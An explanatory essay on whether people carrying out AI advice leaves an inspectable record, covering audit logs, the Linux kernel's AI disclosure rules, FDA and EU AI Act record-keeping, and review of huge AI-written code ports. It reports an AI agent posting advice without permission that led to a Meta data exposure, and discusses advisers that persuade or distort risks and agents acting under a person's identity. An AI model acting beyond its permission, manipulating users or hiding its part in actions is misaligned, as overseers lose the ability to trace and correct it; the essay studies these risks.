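# Legibility of action when humans carry out AI-advised decisions

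## Why would human execution make AI-assisted action easier to inspect?

People at work can get advice from an AI system and carry out the final step themselves, such as sending a payment, merging code or changing a prescription. The alternative is to use an AI agent, a system that carries out steps itself through software tools. One argument for human execution is that when a person carries out each step that matters, the evidence left behind lets others find out later who acted, what that person did and why. This matters most to auditors, courts and regulators, who nearly always examine actions after they happen.

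Take a software engineer at a company where the monthly sales report has stopped working. The account that runs the report, named `reporting`, lacks permission to read a table of invoices. The engineer describes the error to an AI chat system and gets back a short explanation and a one-line database command. The command gives `reporting` permission to read every table in the schema, a schema being a named group of tables. The engineer reads the answer, logs in to the database under their own name, types the command and watches the report run. Four months later an auditor notices that `reporting` can also read the salaries table, which sits in the same schema. (The example is fictional, though real incidents of people following AI advice have the same shape.)

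The auditor can start with the database log, which holds the engineer's account name, the time and the exact text of the command, provided the company had switched on logging for such commands. When asked, the engineer explains that the report was broken, that access to one table would have been enough, and that they used the wider command because the AI system supplied it and it worked. The answer is embarrassing, but it allows the auditor to replace the broad permission with access to the one table and warn the rest of the team about schema-wide commands.

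Suppose instead that the engineer had told an AI agent to get the report running again. The agent reads the error, tries a couple of repairs, runs the same command through a service account (a login that belongs to a program) and reports success. The database log now shows the service account's name. The engineer gave the instruction, an administrator gave the agent its login and a company trained the model, but none of them chose this command. The engineer can explain why the report needed fixing, but not why the fix covered the salaries, because they may never have seen the fix. Agents also keep logs, sometimes very detailed ones, but whether those make up for the lack of a person who chose the command is a separate question.

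### Who, what and why

Legibility here is how well an outsider can tell from the action record who acted, what they did and why. The action record is everything anyone kept about the action: identity, time, content, approvals and stated reasons.

A log can show some of who acted, what they did and why without showing the rest. An account name identifies who acted only if one person uses the account. The log records the command word for word, but the command's effect depended on which tables the schema contained that day, so an auditor who reads only the command still doesn't know what it opened. The reason for the action is the part least likely to be in the log, and is usually in a work ticket or somebody's memory. A stated reason is whatever the person gives, or the record contains, as the reason for an action. It is a genuine reason if the person understands it and it made a difference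 to the decision. "Finance needed the report" is true and explains why the engineer did something, but it doesn't explain why the permission was as broad as it was.

Legibility serves several purposes, which require different information. Investigators need the command, the time and the state of the database to reconstruct what happened. An employee whose salary leaked needs someone who admits to making the decision, and a reason to dispute. The command is enough to correct the permission, but correcting the habit that produced it requires knowing the reason. Legibility also deters mistakes, because engineers who know their name will be on a command read it twice before running it, but only if they expect someone to look at the record.

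Rules about AI often leave out this question of purpose. Most major academic journals now require authors to disclose AI assistance, but Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, complains that the policies impose this duty without a stated purpose. Loi argues that ethics research, which has no agreed standard for AI-assisted work, should at least collect the evidence people will need to judge that work later. This is a fifth use for a record, and a reasonable one wherever norms are still changing. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a workshop paper on peer review and journalism, emphasizes contesting and repair: someone has to explain the error, revise the decision and deal with the consequences.

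### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for human execution as a source of legibility needs all of the following.

1. Every consequential act passes through an identified person. This fails when software acts alone, when a person starts a process and the process does the rest, or when six people share a login.
2. That act leaves a discrete record. It won't if logging is off or the decision happened over the phone. A subtler failure is the single approval that covers four hundred changes, so that no entry corresponds to any one of them.
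3. An outsider can inspect the content. Secrecy is the obvious way to break this, but size and difficulty do it too. A change of ten thousand lines may be on file and open to everyone while nobody has the time, or the knowledge, to follow it.
4. The person can say why. The usual failure is deference, which means acting on advice because of trust in its source, without assessing the grounds for it. People can also supply a reason afterwards that played no part at the time.
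5. The separate records together show what is happening. The failure here is aggregate illegibility, the condition in which people can understand each action but not the combined effect. Forty engineers each make one sensible grant to `reporting`, and the account ends up able to read the whole company's data without anyone having decided that it should.

Requiring a human to type the command ensures that a person is present and, usually, that the action is logged. It doesn't directly ensure that the person understands the command, that the reasons for it are known, or that anyone sees how it fits with other actions. Those depend on how much the person reads, how fast the work arrives and what everyone else is doing. But legibility is a matter of degree, so the argument for human execution can still partly hold if one of its premises fails. For example, an auditor who knows who ran a command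 and what it did can reverse it without knowing why it was run.

People also have some reason to be dishonest about why they acted. Loi argues that authors have most reason to understate AI's part in the work that matters most, because disclosing it there would hurt their reputations most. This argument is based on incentives, not measurement, but it also applies to the engineer, who has little reason to mention the AI chat once the salaries have leaked.

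### The tool AI debate

The proposal to keep AI in an advisory role is older than the current systems, and the people who made it were mostly worried about something other than records. In 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both start from the same instruction: calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D. An agent's next instruction is to execute A. A tool's next instruction is to summarize the calculation for the user, including A itself, its likely intermediate results and other actions that would score well on P. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best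 one, leaving the driver free to change the settings and look at another. (*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a discussion from the year before.)

Karnofsky claims that a tool would allow "transparent views into the AGI's reasoning and predictions", with no reason to fear deliberate deception. This claim concerns the legibility of the machine's calculation. Karnofsky doesn't discuss the legibility of the driver's action, meaning what anyone could later learn about where the driver went and why. The two are connected, because a summary that lists the alternatives gives the user something to reason with. If the chat system had shown the one-table command beside the schema-wide one, the engineer would have had to choose between them and could have reported a reason for the choice. A tool that returns only its recommended action helps much less.

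A person can judge only some AI plans by reading them. *Tools versus agents* imagines an AI that is given the task of preventing human suffering and responds with two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone can choose between those. In his reply to Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, described plans that nobody can judge by reading them. In one example, the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, and the full explanation is a search tree of billions of move sequences. In another, a system outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no human can verify how the protein will fold.

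Yudkowsky argued that requiring plans to be understandable doesn't obviously help, because the system then selects explanations for their effect on the user's mind. A self-fulfilling prophecy scores very well if the score depends on how closely the user's beliefs match what happens next, and a useful falsehood may score better than the truth if only the outcome counts.

A person who can't follow an AI's suggestion can still test it, which partly solves the problem. A chemist can make the protein and try it on cells. The engineer can run the command on a copy of the database and list what `reporting` can now read. "It passed these tests" is a reason the person really has, and another person can repeat the tests. This is enough for a good deal of ordinary work, but much less useful for decisions that come once and can't be undone. Yudkowsky also admitted he had made little progress in saying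 precisely what a human adds by approving an AI's suggestion, and that gap is more awkward for the tool proposal than either example.

People may also stop typing the commands themselves. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described the normal practice as building something that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The commenter saw the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent as the usual course of automation, and even after long experience was still surprised by the results. Yudkowsky made a similar point about software in general. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking, because getting a person's consent would be more trouble than it is worth. An engineer who has pasted thirty correct commands will want to stop pasting.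 The requirement that every act pass through a person is therefore hard to maintain, and people will probably drop it first for small, frequent steps, which are also the ones most likely to add up unnoticed.

### Advice, options and the "gut choice"

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defends the advisory arrangement at much greater length. Drexler pictures many AI services with bounded tasks, instead of a single general agent, and people choosing among the options those services produce. He argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. Machines would take over fast tactical work such as missile defence and high-frequency trading, so no person would make those decisions. Humans would keep the strategic decisions, which they have time to make. A decision maker pressed for time could still scan a menu of good options and make "a quick,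 gut choice". An inspector could then see who made the choice, when they made it and what they chose, but would find almost nothing about why.

Drexler, like Karnofsky, mainly discusses transparency of the AI system. The algorithms may stay opaque, but people can control what information each component receives and watch what passes between components. Drexler also suggests that AI systems describe complex research plans by their expected consequences for people, which would let overseers judge plans whose technical detail they can't follow. This would help overseers inspect the content of a plan, but Drexler only implies that the human's own act would be legible.

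Let V be the value of the outcome and a the advised action. An adviser built to get results gains by raising E[V | a], the expected value if the client acts on the advice, and also by raising P(a), the probability that the client does so. It can therefore gain from persuasion, even when that means distorting the risks. An adviser built to maximize only E[V | a] gains nothing from persuasion, because the expected value given the action doesn't depend on how probable the action is. In the report, Drexler recommended building the second kind but expected that competition would often favour the first, since appealing advice sells. A client influenced by the first kind could give a fluent reason for the decision, but the system would have selected that reason because it works on clients.

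Two proposals from 2025 revived the idea as AI companies turned to agents. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued on grounds of control and power that governments should bar AI that is simultaneously autonomous, general and smarter than people, and keep AI as a tool. He also describes a chief executive whose AI aides give good advice so often that the job becomes clicking approval, which is an argument against relying on the human step. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI", in which one component generates theories to explain data and another answers questions, both with explicit estimates of uncertainty. This design explains the machine's conclusions. Neither proposal depends on the records left by the person who then acts.

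### Tracing an action to someone who understood it

The nearest thing to a philosophical account of the human record comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Tracing, in the abstract's wording, requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. On a quick reading, a log that names a person would satisfy the tracing condition.

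The body of the paper is more demanding, requiring at least one person who understands, or can understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The word "tracing" comes from theories of moral responsibility, where the stock example is a drunk driver who is responsible for a crash because of an earlier, sober choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to many people and machines, and still require that someone properly understand and endorse how the decision is made.

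Their most useful case is one where everyone involved is known. The programmers understand the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails because the knowledge and the responsibility lie with different people. The engineer's company could easily be in the same position, with the AI developer knowing that its model tends to suggest overly broad permissions and the engineer accepting responsibility for the database without knowing this.

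So a human at the keyboard is neither sufficient nor necessary for tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a weapon could remain under control with no operator deciding on each attack, if the people who deployed it understood it well enough and knew they would answer for it. The phrase "in a position to understand" is also loose. An engineer who could have looked up what the command covered, but didn't, arguably meets it. That may be enough for blame, but an engineer who didn't know what the command covered can tell an auditor very little about why it was run.

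Ye makes the same distinction in peer review, between a reviewer who uses AI to polish objections they worked out alone and one who submits AI-generated objections they could not defend. A record of the drafting can show where each objection came from, but not whether the reviewer has adopted it as their own. Ye suggests identifying the particular judgments for which someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result and take responsibility for correcting it, rather than keeping an exhaustive record of prompts and edits. For the engineer, that could mean having to say, before pressing Enter, which tables the command opens and whether the report needs all of them.

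## What does the record of a human-executed action contain, and what does it leave out?

Systems that record human actions tend to keep, in some form, an authenticated identity, a time, the artifact (the thing a person approved or put into effect, such as code, a contract or a prescription), a hash of the artifact, the approval and a stated reason. Each supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw from it.

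The engineer's account name in the database log proves that somebody used the engineer's login. If logging in also required a code from the engineer's phone, it was very probably the engineer. But a colleague using the engineer's unlocked laptop, or a program running in the engineer's session, would have left the same entry.

The recorded time is only as reliable as the clock it came from. A database server uses its own clock, which an ordinary user can't change. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, takes the date of a change from the programmer's machine, which the programmer can set to anything. A reliable time lets an auditor work out what a person could have known when they acted. It can also show that someone approved a long contract forty seconds after receiving it, though a longer gap wouldn't show that they spent the time reading.

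If the system keeps the artifact as the person saw it, the record shows what they approved. But the system may store only part of what was on the screen. For example, a prescribing system could store the prescription without the warning that appeared beside it, even though an investigator would most want to know about that warning.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint, and with a well-designed hash function it should be infeasible to construct a second file with the same one. An auditor who hashes a contract today and gets the value stored two years ago can conclude that the text hasn't changed. This only works if the stored hash was kept somewhere secure, because a person who can alter both the file and the hash can make them match again. Git makes that harder by computing each change's hash partly from the hash of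 the change before it, so altering an old entry alters every later hash, and anyone with an older copy can notice. The hash depends only on the file's contents, so it can't show whether the signer studied the contract for a week or never opened it.

An approval records that a person pressed a button or added a signature. That person may mean that they wrote the document, checked it, have no objection to it, or have the authority to let it through. Unless the system defines what an approval means, the signer can later claim to have meant less than the organization assumed.

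The stated reason, usually free text, is the only field that covers why the person acted. It shows what was written at the time, which at least rules out an explanation invented after the trouble started. It doesn't show that this was the real reason, and it may no longer show that a person wrote it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* include the example of a contributor who asks a generative AI tool to write the changelog for a patch. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developers have secured funding to use Meta's models to review patches and to create and edit commit messages. A clear explanation of a fix can therefore come from the same kind of system that proposed the fix.

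### The Linux kernel's sign-off

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a good test case because its records are public and its developers spent most of 2026 arguing about what should be in them. Contributors email changes, called patches, to maintainers, who pass the good ones up the hierarchy to Linus Torvalds. In December 2025, after a consensus at that year's Maintainers Summit, the developer Sasha Levin proposed rules for patches made with AI help. The project adopted them shortly afterwards, according to the thread under Levin's *[PATCH] README*.

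Under the first version of those rules, the text accompanying a patch would look like this. (The bug and the people are fictional.)

```
net: example: check length before copying header

The driver copied the header before checking its length, so a
short packet could make it read past the end of the buffer.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Developer <ana@example.org>
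Signed-off-by: Ben Maintainer <ben@example.org>
```

The paragraph at the top is the stated reason, and the lines at the bottom are the trailer. "Assisted-by" names the AI tool, the model version and any specialized analysis programs, in this case two that look for errors in C code. The "Signed-off-by" lines show the patch's route from Ana, who submitted it, to Ben, who passed it on. An older kernel text, *Signed-off-by*, explains that the project introduced the procedure to improve "tracking of who did what" as patches moved through several layers of maintainers.

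By signing off, Ana certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that Torvalds introduced in 2004, when the company SCO was claiming in court that Linux contained its code. According to *Sign your work* in the Linux kernel documentation, the signer certifies that they created the contribution "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it under the open source licence indicated in the file. Other clauses cover work based on other suitably licensed code, and patches that someone else has already certified. The signer also accepts that the record will be public and permanent. Ben usually signs off under the clause about other people's patches.

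A sign-off on its own certifies that the signer has the right to contribute the code. It doesn't cover whether the code works, or whether the signer tested or understands it. The kernel has separate tags for some of that, including "Tested-by" and "Reviewed-by". A reviewer who adds "Reviewed-by" declares that they carried out a technical review and know of no problem serious enough to keep the patch out.

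The Linux kernel's AI rules added to the human submitter's duties. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents must not add "Signed-off-by", because only humans can legally certify the origin of a patch. The submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The companion guidelines on generated content say that anyone who can't understand and defend a submission shouldn't send it.

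These are demanding duties, but the trailer has no field for them. "Signed-off-by: Ana Developer" looks the same whether Ana spent a day on the code or accepted it unread. It is also plain text. Git adds the line automatically if the user asks for it with a command-line option, and an AI agent working in Ana's terminal could use the same option. The rule tells everyone who should have added the line, and if someone breaks it the resulting record looks normal. (Programmers can attach a cryptographic signature to a change as well, which ties it to a key, but an agent that can use Ana's key can produce that too.)

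### Why the kernel gave up on "Assisted-by"

The sign-off rule has survived. The other half of the policy, naming the model, lasted less than a year.

Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled in a reply on the kernel mailing list that it had two purposes. Developers could find the patches a particular model had helped write if a court ruled that the model's output infringed copyright, or if the model turned out to favour a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet wouldn't guess whether it would ever prove useful for either purpose.

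In July 2026 several developers criticized the requirement. In *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, Layton (2026) argued that not everyone followed it, that it gave proprietary AI companies free advertising, and that nobody was clear what the information was for. Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Corbet (2026) circulated that change for comment in *Coding-assistants: simplify attribution* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected to dropping the tag altogether. He didn't care which model someone had used, but he wanted to know whether they had used one so he could review the patch accordingly.

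The short tag still didn't record how much the AI had done. One developer, in a message that Brauner (2026) answered, jokingly suggested adding comments that ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". A reviewer would treat those two patches very differently, but both would carry the same tag. Konstantin Ryabitsev found it easy to teach an AI agent to write its own note, such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", so that the human doesn't have to remember to do it. The kernel adopted the short tag without any such note.

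In October the annual Maintainers Summit agreed to abandon it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), citing the Linux news site LWN, reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changesets in the 7.3 development cycle up to its seventh release candidate carried the tag, or about 10 percent. Maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90 percent of contributors now use LLMs.

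Given these figures, a maintainer who saw no tag learned almost nothing about whether AI had helped. Suppose AI had helped with 90 percent of all changesets (Airlie's guess was about people, and a person who uses an LLM may not use it on every patch). Then about 89 percent of the untagged changesets also had AI help. If AI had helped with only half of all changesets, the figure would still be 44 percent.

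Some contributors had never read the rule. Others knew about it and kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash. Their silence is some evidence for Loi's point about the incentive to hide AI use. Concealment is also hard to counter. One participant in the July discussion noted that a contributor can deny having used AI, and that even obvious signs of it in a patch are not definite proof. Thomas Gleixner half-joked at the summit that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead.

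Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman had by then come to support removing the tag. It also reports that Torvalds rejected judging people by their tools, because he thinks what matters is whether they understand what they are doing. The current policy has no "Assisted-by" section and keeps the ban on AI sign-offs.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. Under the generated-content guidelines, contributors should describe the tools they used, the prompts or a summary of them, and the portions affected. The summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The mailing-list archive keeps that email, but the information doesn't automatically become part of the code's history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains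 that nobody will readily be able to tell whether a serious defect came from LLM-generated code. That is true, but the tag was already failing at this, because a search for one model's patches would have missed those from contributors who hadn't disclosed using it.

Torvalds's position is reasonable for a project that can question the contributor and test the code before accepting it. It is less useful to someone investigating five years later, when Ana has changed jobs. The kernel's record is quite good on who made a change and very good on what changed, but the AI's part in why it was made is left to a separate email that people may or may not write.

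### What the law makes people record

Two bodies of law ask for more formal records, and they cover different halves of the problem.

Since August 1997, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations has governed the electronic records and signatures that companies keep under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Each signature must belong to only one person, and a signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. The company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another record. Part 11 also requires a time-stamped audit trail of entries and changes that keeps earlier versions readable, although the FDA said in 2003 that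 it would use discretion in enforcing this requirement.

Requiring a stated meaning prevents a quality manager who releases a batch at a drug factory from later saying that the signature only meant "I saw the email". But the stated meaning is only the manager's claim about what they did, and a manager who never opened the test results can still select "approval" from the menu. Part 11 also doesn't require a reason, though some other FDA rules do. Those for laboratory studies, for example, require anyone who changes a data entry to give the reason for the change.

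Suppose the manager noticed an odd test result, asked a chatbot about it, was told that such readings are usually harmless, and approved the batch. The batch record would contain a name, a time and the word "approval". The audit trail would not include the conversation, which took place in another browser window, because the trail covers only actions that create, change or delete regulated records.

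The European Union's AI Act addresses this through requirements on the AI system. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and the organizations using the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them properly, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, and being able to disregard or override that output.

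Neither article requires the overseer to record why they accepted a recommendation. The Act requires the log to identify the people involved in only one case, remote biometric identification, where a system identifies people by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. The log must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An investigator would know which two people confirmed the match, and roughly when, but not whether the second did more than agree with the first.

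None of this applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, an engineer asking a general chatbot for a database command will normally fall outside them. Some fields separately require decision makers to give reasons for their decisions, but those duties don't create a log of the advice.

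### The missing half of the conversation

The record of a human-executed action usually starts when the person acts. Most of what an investigator would need to understand the AI's influence happens before then, outside that record.

The prompt matters because it shows what the person thought the problem was. A schema-wide command is bad advice if the engineer asked "how do I let `reporting` read the invoices table?", but it is roughly what they asked for if the question was "how do I stop these permission errors for good?" The database log is identical in both cases. The model's answer matters too, since it may have contained a warning that the engineer skipped. Asking again later can't reliably recover that answer, because models can respond differently to the same question, companies replace them, and responses depend on earlier messages in the conversation.

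Rejected options are even harder to recover. If the engineer asked the AI three times and used the third answer because the first two looked complicated, the rejected answers would help explain that choice, but a log of executed commands contains only the third.

A company can log the AI tools it provides, but it usually can't see conversations that an employee has with a chatbot on their own phone or through a personal account. The employee and the provider may still have the history, but the employee can delete their copy, and an auditor has to know the conversation exists before asking for it. When an engineer copies a command from a chatbot and pastes it into a terminal, the command is recorded as the engineer's, with nothing linking it to the conversation.

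When a person carries out a chatbot's advice, the log shows a person acting alone, which makes human execution look better than it should. If the action had gone through a service account, an auditor could at least see from the log that a program acted.

The same thing happens, more seriously, when an AI agent acts under a person's account. Coding agents often run in the engineer's terminal with the engineer's access. If the agent runs the schema-wide command there, the database log shows the engineer's name, as if they had typed it. The argument's first premise, that an identified person carries out each consequential act, is then false, but the record makes it look true. To find out, an auditor would have to find the agent's own logs, if they exist and the engineer mentions the agent. Giving each agent its own login fixes this particular problem. The kernel's instructions to AI assistants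 instead tell them never to send anything themselves and to leave the result for a human to review, which works as long as people set up their agents to comply.

### Two incidents in March 2026

In two incidents at large technology companies, a human acted on bad advice from an AI.

At Meta, an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted a reply without the colleague's permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which cites The Information, an employee then followed the advice and exposed large amounts of company data to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. The exposure lasted over two hours according to ITPro, and nearly two according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026). Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, and told The Guardian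 that "no user data was mishandled". Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said the agent hadn't needed any special access, only a human who trusted its output.

If Meta had only a log of what the employee did, it would see an authorized person making a change at a particular time, and data becoming visible to the wrong people straight afterwards. That is enough to reverse the change, which is the urgent part. But the incident would look like an ordinary mistake, and the obvious response would be to train the employee or restrict their access. Nothing in the log would lead Meta to the forum, the colleague who called on the agent, or the reply that nobody approved, so the agent would remain available to answer more questions.

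Investigators could connect these events because the advice was on a forum where other people could read it. If the employee had asked a chatbot privately, they would have had to rely on the employee to remember the conversation and choose to mention it.

A record can also leave out the human. The OECD's incident monitor carries an AI-generated summary, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*. It attributes the exposure to a rogue agent that gave bad advice and acted without approval, and omits the employee who followed the advice. A reader would probably conclude that the agent had changed the permissions itself. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would then restrict the agent's access, which wasn't the problem.

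The Amazon case is more contested. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to the newspaper's account, as summarized in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an internal document for a meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions of the document.

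Amazon replied in a public statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the cause of this one was "unrelated to AI". Its systems, it said, had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

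Some of this disagreement is about how to categorize incidents. An engineer who changes a system on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code, so the deleted phrase and Amazon's denial could both be accurate about that incident. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the number of incidents, because the document described a pattern and Amazon acknowledges one case. The deletion doesn't show which account is right, since people remove text from drafts when it is embarrassing as well as when it is wrong.

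At least four things contributed to the incident: a wiki page that nobody had updated, a tool that treated it as current, an engineer who believed the tool, and a system that let one mistake spread. A log of the engineer's action would cover only the third and perhaps the fourth. It would support calling the cause a user error, which is defensible but leaves out the wiki page and the tool. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, which it could do usefully only after learning where the advice had come from. If the company had corrected the engineer and left the wiki alone, the tool could have given the same answer to the next person who asked.

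The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report of an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, said the meeting would partly be used to introduce new safeguards. These included a requirement that more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. CNBC, which obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. Managers may have proposed the sign-off rule and never adopted it, in which case the email and the denial are both genuine.

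Such a rule would have had the kernel's problem anyway, because a senior engineer can only give AI-assisted changes a second look if the junior engineer identifies them. An engineer who read AI advice and then typed the change by hand might not think of it as AI-assisted, and the change itself would not show that it was.

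## What does a signature mean when the work is too large or too difficult to understand?

A senior engineer's review also helps only if the engineer can understand the change. AI systems can now produce code, contracts and plans faster than anyone can read them, often in subjects the signer has never studied. The volume, difficulty or consequences of the work can each make it hard for the signer to understand, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

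### Volume, difficulty and consequence

When work is too large, the signer could understand any page of it but does not have time to read them all. This is the usual problem with a software change of half a million lines, or a plan of 6,000 scheduled tasks for moving a hospital to a new building. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares two patent applications that each need a single decision. One has three claims and a ten-page specification, while the other has fifty claims, a 120-page specification and eighty cited references.

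Even ten lines can be too difficult for the person signing them to understand. A programmer may follow every step of a short encryption routine without knowing whether it is safe, because that depends on mathematics they never learned. A finance director may be unable to work through the interest formula in a loan agreement, and a charity's trustees may approve a plan for treating a village's water without knowing any chemistry. Another week of reading won't help these people much, because they need someone who knows the subject.

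Opacity of consequence is harder to notice because the signer has read and understood every line. The engineer's schema-wide command was one short line, but what it opened depended on which tables were in the schema. A loan contract may let the lender demand immediate repayment if the company defaults on any other debt, while the company's other loan treats late accounts as a default. Filing the accounts a week late could then make both loans due. A maintenance plan may list a power cut on page 3 and servicing of the backup generator on page 40, both for the same Tuesday. An expert might catch these problems by reading, but it is safer to run the command on a copy of the database, work out what both loans would require in a bad year, or rehearse the power cut.

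An AI-written summary is short and uses plain words, so it seems to help with all three. But the signer has then understood only the summary, and has to trust that it left out nothing important.

### How long would the reading take?

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the original at 535,496 lines without comments. One engineer supervised the port, with about 64 instances of Claude working at once, and merged it into Bun's main codebase after 11 days. By July the Rust code came to about 780,000 lines. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.)

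GitHub's rewrite was about as large but slower. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company moved the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant to Rust in about 14.5 weeks, through 128 pull requests (proposed sets of changes that colleagues can review before accepting). The new code has more than 800,000 lines. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) says a much smaller port, of parts of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine, produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks.

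Research on code review gives a rough idea of how fast people can read code and still find mistakes. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), based on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, advises staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analysed several hundred programs from a training course for engineers and found that individual reviewers were effective at 200 lines an hour or slower. Even at that pace, they found only a little over half of the defects.

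| Work | Lines | Reading time at 300 lines an hour | Reading time at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, original Zig | 535,496 | 1,785 hours (45 weeks) | 2,677 hours (67 weeks) |
| Bun, new Rust | about 780,000 | 2,600 hours (65 weeks) | 3,900 hours (98 weeks) |
| GitHub Copilot runtime, new Rust | over 800,000 | 2,667 hours (67 weeks) | 4,000 hours (100 weeks) |
| Ladybird, new Rust | about 25,000 | 83 hours (2 weeks) | 125 hours (3 weeks) |

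These weeks assume 40 hours of nothing but reading, which is optimistic because Cohen also found that reviewers get worse after an hour or so. A mechanical translation should be quicker to read than unfamiliar code, since a reviewer who knows the original can skim the parts that look the same. But checking one properly means reading both versions, which for Bun total 1.3 million lines.

If Sumner had read Rust for twelve hours a day on each of the 11 days, at 300 lines an hour, he would have covered about 39,600 lines, or 5 percent of the final code. Nobody could have read all of it before merging. At GitHub, five people could have read all the code, but it would have taken them the whole 14.5 weeks, with about 21 hours of reading for the average pull request. Reading the Ladybird port would have taken about as long as producing it. So AI help doesn't always produce more code than people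 can read, and teams can choose how much to generate before somebody looks at it.

Naito writes the general condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L is larger than C, only a share of the necessary review can take place, equal to C/(V × L). For the twelve-hour days above, that share is 132/2,600, or about 5 percent. Hiring more reviewers raises C, but if the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling C postpones the shortfall by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical and Naito hasn't calibrated it.

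We have better evidence for what reviewers do when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### What the engineers checked instead

Sumner put most of the human effort into instructions and checks. In about three hours of discussion, he and Claude produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Claude then listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and Sumner read over the results. After a trial run on three of the 1,448 files, two other instances of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

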